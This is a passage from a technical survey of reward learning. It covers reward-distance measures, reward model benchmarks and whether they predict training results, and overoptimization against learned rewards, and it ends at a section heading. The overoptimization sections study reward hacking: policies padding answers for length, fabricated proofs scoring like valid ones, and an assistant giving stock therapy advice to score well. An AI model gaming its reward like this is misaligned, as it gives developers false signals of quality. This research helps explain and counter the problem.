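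DARD also gives up some of EPIC's generality, because it assumes that the environment will work the same way when the policy is in use. Wulfe and colleagues found it unsuitable where neighbouring steps all earn nearly the same reward, because it then mostly compares noise. This happens, for example, when a robot moves in tiny steps and gets a smooth reward for approaching a goal.

### A stricter guarantee

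Skalse and colleagues, including Adam Gleave, the lead author of the EPIC paper, object that EPIC's bound on regret grows with the size of the reward's numbers rather than with the gap between what the best and worst policies earn. A loss of 1 point is trivial if that gap is 1,000, but it is the largest possible loss if the gap is 1. The reward's numbers can be huge even when all policies earn nearly the same. In the two-state example, the bound is ten times as large for the shaped reward as for the true one, although the two are equivalent.

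Their own family of measures is called STARC, for Standardised Reward Comparison. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ under reward $R_1$. If $R_2$ rates policy $\pi_2$ at least as highly as $\pi_1$, then every STARC distance $d$ satisfies

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \;\le\; U\,\big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\; d(R_1,R_2)$$

for some constant $U$. This covers any two policies, not just the best ones. Skalse and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound, which says that for some pair of policies the loss is at least a fixed multiple of the right-hand side. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case regret. They showed that EPIC has neither bound when regret is measured this way.

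EPIC fails the lower bound partly because it distinguishes rewards that are interchangeable in a given environment. Suppose an action leads to B or C with equal probability. One reward gives 10 for B and 0 for C, and another gives 5 for either. Every policy has the same expected return under both, so the STARC distance between them is zero, but the EPIC distance is not. The two rewards would no longer be equivalent if the probabilities changed. EPIC is therefore more suitable if the environment might change in unknown ways, and STARC is more suitable if the developer knows which environment the policy will run in.

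DARD has no proven regret bound, and Skalse and colleagues found a simple case where it gives the wrong result. Three states form a ring, and every action moves the agent to the next state. Two rewards differ only on steps that can't happen, so every policy earns the same under both. The DARD distance between them is still positive because one of its terms uses impossible steps.

One way to calculate a STARC distance is to pick a fixed policy, such as choosing actions at random, and estimate the return $V(s)$ it would collect from each state. The standardized reward for a step is then the average of $R - V(s) + \gamma V(s')$ over the possible next states. In the two-state example, this again gives 0.5 for steps into B and −0.5 for steps into A. The last stages are to divide each standardized reward by its overall size and measure the distance between the two results.

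Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation with regret was 0.78 for EPIC, 0.78 for DARD and 0.86 for this STARC measure. These figures are better evidence than the maze results, where the rewards fell into two obvious groups, but each environment was small enough to calculate everything exactly. On the robot-arm task, the researchers had to estimate the STARC distance from samples. Their estimate for the true reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90, when the correct distance is 0 and the maximum is 2. The estimates still put four altered rewards in the expected order, but a developer couldn't have learned much from a single value.

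### When most transitions are missing

Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) point out in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* that recorded data contain only a small part of the transitions these formulas need. A 10-by-10 grid has 10,000 pairs of starting and ending squares, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 different moves. In an eight-state example, they standardized shaped rewards that should all have come out as zero. With 77 percent of the transitions missing, EPIC's results had a standard deviation of 7.4.

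The Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) averages over steps that follow from the recorded ones, and adds four terms to cancel the shaping that would otherwise remain. Its proven limit on the remaining error is half of DARD's and a third of EPIC's, assuming that few of the steps the agent could actually make are missing from the data. In grid tests where only moves to neighbouring squares were possible, SRRD recognized equivalent rewards much more reliably than DARD or EPIC.

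The researchers also used the distances to guess which of several agents a reward belonged to. In the strategy game StarCraft II, with the game's own score as the reward, SRRD identified the correct agent 76.5 percent of the time, compared with 69.5 percent for DARD and 67.4 percent for EPIC. Across 28 such tests, SRRD was significantly better than EPIC in 22 and than DARD in 24. These results show that SRRD can tell agents apart, but not that it can predict regret.

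Nyanhongo and colleagues left STARC out of these tests because of how much computation it needs. Estimating $V(s)$ takes many rounds of calculation, and in a large environment it requires training a neural network. They call this somewhat contradictory, since direct comparison was supposed to avoid that kind of work. The objection is strongest when a developer wants to screen many rewards quickly. Still, evaluating one fixed policy is easier than finding the best one, and the evaluation doesn't have to be repeated in search of a better policy.

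### When there is no true reward

All four distances need a second reward function to compare the learned one with. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends them when a dataset already contains true rewards, which Gleave and colleagues concede is rare outside benchmarks. They suggest comparing learned rewards with one another instead, since a result that several methods reach independently is more likely to be correct. But reward models can also agree because they share a bias.

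Human rankings can replace the reference reward. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) ask a person to rank several trajectories, then calculate Kendall's tau between this ranking and the reward's ranking. The result doesn't change under potential shaping if all the trajectories start in the same way. In a study with 11 practitioners, the success rate in choosing a reward that trained a good policy rose by 41 percent when they saw this number.

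When a true reward exists, the same calculation can be done without human rankings. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used it for the ranking correlations in their traffic test, with 500 recorded trajectories. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), rewards learned by one established method reached a correlation of 0.88 on a simulated running task but only 0.35 on a standing one. However, rankings cover only the behaviour in the examples, and human rankings are as noisy as the judgments behind them.

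For a language model that gives a single response, potential shaping can only add an arbitrary constant to all of a prompt's scores, and subtracting their average would remove it. But nobody has the true reward for a summary or an essay, so developers usually test language reward models on held-out human comparisons. Even if the true reward were known, a distance calculated on current responses would be a poor guide to how well the learned reward matches it on the quite different responses a policy may produce after further training.

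## Do reward model benchmarks predict the result of training?

Developers usually check a reward model's accuracy before they train a policy on it. A reward model benchmark is a public set of prompts with responses whose correct order is known. Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the reward model scores the best response highest.

Benchmark scores predict best-of-N results fairly well. For reinforcement learning, they help developers reject bad reward models but predict poorly which of several decent ones will train the best policy.

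### From RewardBench to RewardBench 2

Early tests used held-out comparisons from existing training datasets, where disagreement between raters limits accuracy to about 60 to 70 percent. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 pairs in which one response is better for a clear reason, such as a bug in the other one's code. The pairs cover chat, safety, mathematics and code. In some of the harder pairs, the worse response is polished but answers a slightly different question. RewardBench also counts the older test sets towards its overall score, at half weight.

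Random guessing scores 50 percent on RewardBench. The best reward model in the 2024 paper scored 89.0 percent overall and 96.9 percent on ordinary chat, which left little room to tell good models apart.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, built a harder successor with 1,865 prompts. About 70 percent of them are real messages to chatbots that nobody had published before, which makes it less likely that a reward model has seen them in training. In most sections, each prompt comes with one right response and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25 percent. The overall score is the plain average of six sections:

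- **Factuality.** The wrong responses contain factual errors, some of which the researchers had told a language model to slip in. They kept a prompt only if two other language models agreed on which response was accurate.
- **Precise instructions.** The right response obeys a rule such as "Answer without the letter u", which a program can check.
- **Mathematics.** The researchers checked every example by hand.
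- **Safety.** The right response handles a risky request properly, often by refusing it.
- **Focus.** The wrong responses answer a slightly altered version of the prompt.
- **Ties.** Several answers are equally good.

The last section has 102 prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one. The gap between the lowest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one should also be larger than the spread of scores among the correct answers. A reward model that scores "red" far above "green" would fail this second test, and a policy trained on it could learn to always answer "red".

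Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original. Part of this drop probably comes from the format, which requires a model to rank the correct response above three wrong ones. If a model ranks the correct response above any single wrong one 90 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, it ranks it above all three only 73 percent of the time. The top score in the RewardBench 2 paper is 84.1, from a Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters. That model scored 98.4 on focus but only 66.3 on precise instructions.

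Among other benchmarks of this period, RM-Bench reuses RewardBench's prompts but varies the length and style of the responses to test whether these affect the reward model's judgments. RMB uses prompts from real chatbot users and takes its preferences from an AI judge.

The choice of benchmark may matter less than these differences suggest. Across 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues trained themselves, RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.96 with RM-Bench scores and 0.97 with RewardBench scores. Three of the 17 were deliberately bad, which raises these correlations. Scores on the two versions of RewardBench agreed less for other developers' reward models, possibly because those developers tuned their models to the first version.

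### Picking the best of 16 responses

Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models by best-of-N. Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model trained only by imitation, wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven tests of mathematics, code, factual knowledge and other skills. Each reward model then picked one response per prompt. The reward models' RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with the average quality of their picks.

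The researchers chose a fairly weak language model because, when they tried stronger ones, so many of the 16 responses were already correct that the choice of reward model made less difference. The result therefore applies best to tasks that the policy still often gets wrong. Most of the seven tests also have answers that a program can check, so they are not strictly open-ended.

*PRMB* (2026) covers a more open-ended case, long counselling conversations. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.70 with best-of-N results, compared with 0.63 for RewardBench 2. The difference is small, and the paper judged each chosen response by how closely it resembled a counsellor's reference response, so a good reply in different words would score badly.

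### Policies judged by people

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) checked their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, against human opinion of policies trained with the reward models. One part of the benchmark contains 16,038 votes by Chatbot Arena users. The other contains 2,555 prompts with checkable answers and 32 responses per prompt.

They took nine leading reward models and used each to train its own copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct:

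1. The untrained model wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts.
2. The reward model scored them. Its favourite became the preferred response, and one of the 16, drawn by rank, became the rejected response.
3. The copy trained on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones without any reinforcement learning.
4. The nine finished policies went on Chatbot Arena without their names, and users cast 12,190 votes over six days.

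The best policy was rated 38 points above the untrained model, which corresponds to winning about 55 percent of direct comparisons between the two. Four of the nine policies did no better than the untrained model, although all nine reward models were popular and had high RewardBench scores.

Accuracy on the human votes was the best predictor of a policy's rating, with a correlation of 0.77. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the rating. The researchers had picked reward models from near the top of the RewardBench ranking, where scores differ little and other qualities can easily outweigh those differences, so the negative correlation doesn't mean that a high score is harmful.

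With nine reward models, the 95 percent confidence interval around 0.77 runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also compared many measures and reported the best one, which tends to overstate how well it performs.

A reward model's accuracy on its weakest categories of prompt predicted the trained policies' ratings slightly better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit any area where the reward model is weak. Each reward model's judgments also rank the 20 language models that wrote the responses. How well this ranking matched the human one had almost no relation to the trained policies' ratings. Training needs a reward model that can tell individual responses apart, but a reward model can rank whole models well despite many mistakes on single responses, because those mistakes can average out.

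### Reinforcement learning and the reward model's family

The DPO experiment used the reward models only to choose which responses to prefer, but reinforcement learning also uses the size of the gap between scores. Malik and colleagues used their 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO. The table shows the range of scores in each group. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on the nine tests used to measure the PPO results.

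| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, trained on prompts similar to the policy's | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, but with deliberately reversed labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, trained on other prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

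RewardBench 2 correctly identified the three bad reward models. Among the nine in the first row, though, a 19-point gap in benchmark score had almost no effect on the trained policy. The correlation within this group is about −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero with nine runs. The best policy came from a reward model that scored only 55.6.

The Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores and gave the best results in best-of-16 sampling, but PPO with them barely improved the policy. Results were similar with a weaker KL penalty. The other benchmarks tested, including RM-Bench and Preference Proxy Evaluations, also failed to predict the weak PPO results.

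A surprisingly small mismatch was enough, since Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B SFT descend from the same pretrained model and differ only in their later training. The researchers did not try more distant families because PPO is complicated to run when the reward model and policy split text into tokens differently. They found that reward models tend to rank responses from their own lineage a little higher than other reward models do, but they didn't test whether this preference caused the loss. They tested only three Llama-based reward models and one policy, so the size of the effect on other systems is unclear.

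### When another reward model stands in for people

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, used reward models in place of human judges, which let them run many more comparisons. They trained ten reward models on the same data with different shares of the labels reversed. They then treated each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect copies of it, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they measured how much of the possible improvement a policy achieved when it trained on the copy instead of the true reward.

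The correlation between accuracy and this result was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.64 for PPO. Reward models with nearly equal accuracy could still lead to quite different policies. Real reward models differ in their training data, architecture and biases as well as in label noise, so accuracy is probably a weaker predictor for them than it was here.

Wen and colleagues also studied which test questions best predict training results. The most useful pairs contrasted a middling response with a poor one for best-of-N, and a very good response with a middling one for PPO. This is probably because PPO moves the policy further, so the reward model has to score better responses. Testing on more responses per prompt also improved the prediction, even with the same total number of labels. RewardBench 2 uses four responses per prompt, which is consistent with this finding.

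In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small T5 language models to answer factual questions, using reward models saved at various stages of reward model training. The best policies on relevance, factuality and completeness came from moderately accurate reward models rather than the most accurate ones.

This is weak evidence that a reward model can be too accurate, because the three other reward models that judged the policies were correct only about 70 to 78 percent of the time, hardly better than the most accurate reward models in the experiment. The researchers attribute the result to overfitting, but also report that the most successful reward models gave more varied scores on two of the three tasks.

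### A benchmark for personal preferences

In the benchmarks so far, the same response counts as better for every user. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 pairs in which the better response depends on who is asking. An existing dataset lists what each user wanted from an answer, and Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that covers these points and another that avoids them. Human raters scored the first kind between 4.8 and 5 out of 5 for meeting the user's wishes, and the second about 1.5. Both kinds averaged above 4.5 for factual accuracy.

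Gemini 3 Flash had the highest accuracy of any reward model in any of the three subject areas, at 75.94 percent. In the main test, the prompt did not include the user's history, so the reward models could only do better than chance where personal wishes overlap with what most people like. Adding the raw history to the prompt made them less accurate. Training a separate model to turn the history into a list of likely wishes worked better.

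Ma and colleagues' results don't support their claim that accuracy on their benchmark faithfully predicts how a reward model will steer a policy. They used six reward models to select responses or train policies, and benchmark accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the results of best-of-16 selection and 0.37 with the results of PPO training. Two random rankings of six items would correlate at 0.37 or higher about a quarter of the time. Earlier personal benchmarks had lower correlations, between 0.03 and 0.14. The researchers point out that each accuracy score is based on hundreds of pairs, but that doesn't help much when there are only six reward models to compare.

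### Why a perfectly accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

Suppose a policy gives two responses to a prompt equally often. One reward model scores the better response 1 and the worse one 0, and another scores them 0.51 and 0.50. Both models are perfectly accurate, because accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the gap between the scores.

In policy-gradient training, the strength of an update depends on how far the score is from the average. The first reward model produces updates of +0.5 and −0.5, and the second produces +0.005 and −0.005. The second signal is 100 times weaker, so the policy learns much more slowly.

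With a KL penalty, training for longer no longer makes up for this delay. When $\beta = 0.05$, the policy with the best trade-off between reward and penalty gives the better response almost every time under the first reward model, but only 55 percent of the time under the second.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, describe this with reward variance, the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's own responses to a prompt. It is 0.25 for the first reward model above and 0.000025 for the second. They proved that the time $t$ needed to raise the average reward by a given amount satisfies

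$$t \ge \frac{c}{V^{1/3}}$$

where $V$ is the average reward variance at the start of training and $c$ depends on the policy, the penalty and the size of the improvement. If $V$ falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time becomes ten times as long. The bound holds for the true reward as well as the learned one.

They also proved that a reward model can rank almost every pair of responses wrongly and still train a policy faster than a perfectly accurate one, as long as it scores one excellent response far above everything else. This is an extreme case, and part of the proof assumes a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every possible response.

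Reward variance depends on which responses the policy is likely to produce, so the same reward model can suit one policy but not another. When Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models, the best reward model varied from one policy to the next, which is another reason a single leaderboard can't identify the best reward model for everyone.

In their main experiment, they trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on several reward models, using a high-quality reward model as the true reward. One of the reward models ranked every pair of responses correctly but gave them rewards that were close together. The variance of its rewards was 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the five ordinary reward models, which were only 59 to 66 percent accurate on the policy's own responses. The perfectly accurate reward model improved the policy much more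 slowly than less accurate ones did. In the first two passes through the data, training on one of the ordinary reward models improved the policy more than training on the true reward, whose variance was 0.26.

After one training pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on a standard dataset. The second correlation is negative partly because the researchers included a perfectly accurate reward model that they had designed to work badly in training. The correlation for accuracy could be higher with a more ordinary selection of reward models.

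### Errors that help

Some ranking mistakes can speed up training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) show in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* how training can get stuck on a fairly good response. Suppose the best response has a true reward of 1, a fairly good one has 0.8 and all others have −1. The policy starts with a 1 percent chance of giving the best response and a 20 percent chance of giving the fairly good one, so its average reward is −0.62.

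In the simplified model, the push on a response is its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. This is 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016 for the best response and 0.2 × 1.42 = 0.284 for the mediocre one. The policy therefore moves towards the mediocre response and can stay there for a long time. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre response −1, the policy can move directly to the best one. An accuracy test that compared the mediocre response with a bad one would count this score as a mistake.

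Other mistakes barely matter because they involve responses that the policy almost never gives or that training makes less likely anyway. Shang and colleagues therefore changed the accuracy measure so that it doesn't count an error when all the wrong responses score below the policy's average. They compared the new measure with the original on four language models, each trained with 13 reward models. The new measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better, but its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. The true reward again came from another reward model, though the trends were similar when a GPT model judged the policies.

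### Does rescaling the rewards solve the problem?

Rescaling would solve the problem in the two-response example. Multiplying the second reward model's scores by 100 would make the gap between its two scores as large as the first model's. Trainers often do something similar by dividing a reward model's scores by their overall standard deviation.

Razin and colleagues had already put all their reward models on the same scale before training, and the effect remained. A single scaling factor can't change the size of the gaps between responses to the same prompt relative to the differences between prompts. Suppose a reward model scores every response to one prompt near 1 and every response to another near 0, with gaps of only 0.01 between responses to the same prompt. The overall standard deviation is about 0.5, so dividing by it widens these gaps only to 0.02. The large difference between the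 prompts doesn't help, because training can change the policy's responses but not its prompts.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common alternative to PPO, rescales scores separately for each prompt. It samples several responses, subtracts their average score and, in its standard form, divides by their standard deviation. If one reward model scores two responses 1 and 0 and another scores them 0.51 and 0.50, both pairs become +1 and −1, which removes the difference in strength between the two models' rewards.

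Rescaling also magnifies noise. If two equally good responses happen to score 0.501 and 0.500, they too become +1 and −1, and the policy gets as strong a push from a meaningless difference as from an important one. Rescaling can't separate sampled responses that the reward model scores the same.

The experiments don't establish how much per-prompt rescaling helps overall. Shang and colleagues got similar results with GRPO, so using it did not make accuracy a good predictor. Razin and colleagues also report GRPO runs that agree with their theory, but the public reward models they compared differ in many ways besides the size of their gaps.

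### Looking beyond the order of the scores

A few measures use more information than accuracy does. In the main experiment by Razin and colleagues, the average of accuracy and reward variance correlated at 0.94 with the gain in true reward, more strongly than either measure alone. This average requires responses from the policy, so a public leaderboard can't provide it in advance for every developer.

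*Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) tests whether reward models' confidence is justified. It converts their scores for the four responses to each RewardBench 2 prompt into probabilities and compares these with how often the top-scoring response is right. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate, but the correlation was imperfect, so it could be useful for a developer to check both.

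Some newer reward models are language models that write out their reasons before choosing between responses. For these, *R-Align* (2026) found that accuracy alone only weakly predicted the trained policy's performance. A score that also checks the reasons, calculated on HelpSteer3, had a correlation of 0.95 with that performance. A reward model that makes the right choice for a bad reason may be relying on a pattern that fails on other responses.

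### What accuracy is still good for

Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, so the reward model that gives scores of 1 and 0 makes the same choices as the one that gives 0.51 and 0.50. Razin and colleagues proved that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this use. This also helps explain why accuracy was a good predictor in the DPO experiment, where the reward models only had to pick the better responses.

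In reinforcement learning, the reward model's accuracy matters more as training continues. High reward variance makes the learned reward rise quickly, but the true reward rises with it only if the reward model is accurate. One public reward model had the highest variance for every policy Razin and colleagues tried. Training with it produced the largest gains in its own score but not the largest gains in true reward, because it was inaccurate. Policies trained with more accurate reward models also usually changed less to reach a given level of true reward.

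The prompts and responses in the accuracy test should resemble those in training. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with high accuracy on a standard dataset but low accuracy on the policy's own responses worked poorly for training. Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from testing on the policy's own responses, but their reward models differed only in label noise, so there was less reason to expect a model to be accurate on the dataset but inaccurate on the policy's responses.

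Malik and colleagues advise developers who plan to use PPO to copy the training recipe of the top reward model on the leaderboard and apply it to a model from the same lineage as the policy, rather than simply download the top model.

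## What happens when a policy is optimized hard against a learned reward?

Even a well-chosen reward model makes mistakes, so a response can score highly because it is good or because the model overrates it. Optimizing for high scores therefore favors overrated responses as well as good ones, and harder optimization favors responses that the model overrates by more.

### Why the winning score is too high

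Best-of-N is the simplest case. Suppose the true quality of a policy's responses follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward model's score is the true quality plus a random error that follows the same curve. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the expected true quality of a response with score $s$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{quality} \mid s] = s \times \frac{\text{variance of quality}}{\text{variance of quality} + \text{variance of error}}$$

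Here the fraction is one half, so on average half of any high score is error. The highest-scoring of 16 responses has a score of 2.5 but a true quality of only 1.25. With a perfect reward model, the selected response would have a quality of 1.77.

Errors of this kind make the score too optimistic, but more selection still helps because true quality rises half as fast as the score. Quality can fall only if the errors are worst among the highest-scoring responses. Suppose one response in 1,000 has a flaw that makes the reward model score it above all responses without the flaw, even though its true quality is −5.

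| Responses sampled | Score of the winner, random errors only | True quality, random errors only | True quality with the rare flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 16 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 40 | 3.1 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | −2.3 |

Suppose a policy produces a flawed response once per 1,000 samples on average, and the reward model scores it above all others. The response rarely appears among 40 samples, but it has a 63 percent chance of appearing among 1,000, and picking the highest-scoring sample then always selects it. Reinforcement learning can lead to the same response faster, because each time it appears, its high score makes the policy more likely to produce it again.

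Gao and colleagues think most of the decline in their experiments comes from errors that grow as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) traces such errors to reducing many qualities to one number. A valid proof and a fabricated one may get the same score, and the fabricated one is easier to produce. Exploiting these errors is called "reward hacking", a term that also covers exploiting loopholes in handwritten rewards.

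### A large reward model in place of people

To measure the decline, Gao and colleagues replaced the human raters with a large "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from the InstructGPT project. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always choosing the response it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's gold score.

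They plotted the gold score against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) had already found that the learned reward rises roughly linearly with $d$. This is expected for small changes to a policy, because the reward grows in proportion to the change and the KL divergence grows with the square of the change.

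The gold score rose, peaked and fell. Two formulas fitted it well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The starting policy has a gold score of 0. The coefficient $a$ sets how fast the score rises at first, and $b$ sets how strongly overoptimization lowers it. Both depend on the reward model and the optimization method.

With invented values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$ for best-of-N, the gold score is 0.75 at $d = 1$, peaks at 1 when $d = 2$, returns to 0.75 at $d = 3$, and falls to its starting value of 0 at $d = 4$. The KL divergence, $d^2$, is usually calculated for best-of-N as $\log N - (N-1)/N$, so the peak comes at about 147 samples per prompt. Losing the whole gain would take about 24 million samples per prompt, which would be too expensive for most users. Reinforcement learning isn't limited by sampling cost in this way, and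 without a penalty, its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula is less reliable near $d = 0$, where it implies an infinite slope. The two curves also can't be compared at the same $d$, because reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence for the same improvement. The two methods look much more alike in a plot of gold score against proxy score, though reinforcement learning reaches a somewhat higher peak gold score.

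Over-optimization also occurs with DPO and similar methods, which can skip the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula used for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods' results, with win rates judged by GPT-4 replacing the gold score.

These experiments treat the gold model's scores as the truth, so the curves leave out any gap between raters' choices and what people really want. With human raters, a policy could also exploit the raters' mistakes, and true quality could peak earlier than a gold model's scores would indicate.

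### What moves the peak

Larger proxy reward models gave higher peaks. In reinforcement learning, $a$ was about the same for every size, while $b$ shrank smoothly as the reward model grew. In the best-of-N example, halving $b$ moves the peak from $d = 2$ to $d = 4$ and doubles its height.

More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, reward models of every size did hardly better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same ones four times did not help. Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

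Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}$$

They treat optimization as picking the best item from a large collection. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and in this simplified model they carry no information about any others. The best of $2M$ draws from a bell curve is about $\sqrt{2 \log 2M}$ standard deviations above the average. That is 3.8 for 600 comparisons and 5.2 for 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises this maximum by little more than a third.

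The test of the formula used a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. With the smallest proxy, the square root of $\log M$ explained 99.2 percent of the variation in peak gold reward and $\log M$ explained 99.0 percent, so the test barely distinguishes them. Growth in proportion to $M$ explained only 57 percent. On the fitted curve, going from 600 to about 10,000 comparisons improves peak gold reward as much as adding the next 290,000. The pattern held, with a slightly looser fit, when realistic noise changed 33.6 percent of the labels.

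The formula also suggests how far to optimize. Ten times as many comparisons justify raising the KL divergence by only about 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-N and a reweighting of sampled responses that imitates reinforcement learning, but they did not train any policies, so this rule still needs testing in ordinary RLHF.

### Longer answers

Length is the best-documented feature that policies exploit. Raters prefer longer responses, so the reward model learns to score them higher, and policy training then pushes length beyond the range where it is a sign of quality.

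Singhal and colleagues measured how much of the reward gained in training came from length. They sorted responses into groups of similar length and compared reward scores before and after training within each group. On WebGPT, a set of long answers to questions, average length rose from 100 to 230 tokens, and only 2 percent of the gain in reward remained when they compared responses of similar length. The share that remained was 27 percent for a set of conversations and 53 percent for technical questions, where the answers were already close to the length limit.

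A test that rewarded only length suggests that much of the extra text was useless. The reward aimed for a moderate length, and the resulting WebGPT answers averaged 118 tokens. Simulated raters preferred them to the starting policy's answers 56 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for the 230-token answers produced by training on the learned reward. The simulated raters were language models that may favour length themselves, so both figures are weak evidence of answer quality.

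Attempts to remove the length bias had drawbacks. Tripling the KL penalty shortened WebGPT answers to 120 tokens, but the simulated raters then preferred them to the standard policy's answers only 45 percent of the time. Balancing the comparisons so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones removed the link between score and length on WebGPT, but it also lowered the reward model's accuracy from 61.5 to 52.6 percent, barely above chance. The reward model had apparently learned little about these answers except their length. In the DPO experiments, a length correction did not prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse.

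Optimizing against a learned reward can make a policy's outputs longer or shorter, depending on what the reward measures. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that training a policy for summary quality made its summaries too wordy, while training it for factual accuracy made them too short, since a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong.

### KL penalties and early stopping

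In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the KL penalty, the usual safeguard against overoptimization, did not change the gold score a policy reached at a given distance from its starting point. The penalty made training level off earlier, with much the same effect as stopping it by hand. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

More recent evidence supports this. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on scores from an AI judge, with penalty weights from 0 to 0.1. Evaluation by a stronger judge showed similar reward hacking at every weight. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains why. The penalty shrinks the set of policies training can reach, but training still maximizes the faulty score within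 that set.

A strong enough penalty can prevent overoptimization by stopping the policy before it reaches the peak. A penalty weight of 0.2 did this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023), but the policy ended up clearly worse than it could have been.

Many developers switch the penalty off for reasoning models, but this doesn't show that learned rewards are safe without it. *DAPO* (2025), one such training system, removed the penalty because good reasoning may require large changes to the policy. It also replaced the reward model with an automatic check of the final answer to avoid reward hacking.

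Updating the reference model in the penalty may work better than changing the penalty's weight. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), periodically replacing the starting model in the penalty with the current policy gave better gold scores on a summarization task than a fixed penalty or one that weakened over time. The suggested explanation is that each reset keeps the policy near responses whose high reward-model scores have so far been accurate.

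Early stopping is simple if the developer can see when the gold score peaks, but real tasks have no gold score. Anthropic's researchers split their comparisons into two halves, trained a reward model on each, and used one to train the policy and the other to check it. The two models' scores agreed at first, but the second model's scores gradually fell below the first's, and this gap gives a rough signal of when to stop. The researchers point out that the signal comes too late if the two models share errors.

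A single stopping point may also not suit every part of the reward. An early version of Anthropic's assistant recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had trained too much on harmlessness and too little on helpfulness. When collecting comparisons about harmful requests, they had asked raters to pick the *more* harmful response. The reward model could therefore learn from the data what to avoid, but not what a thoughtful answer looks like, and a stock reply was enough to get a very high score.

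### Several reward models instead of one

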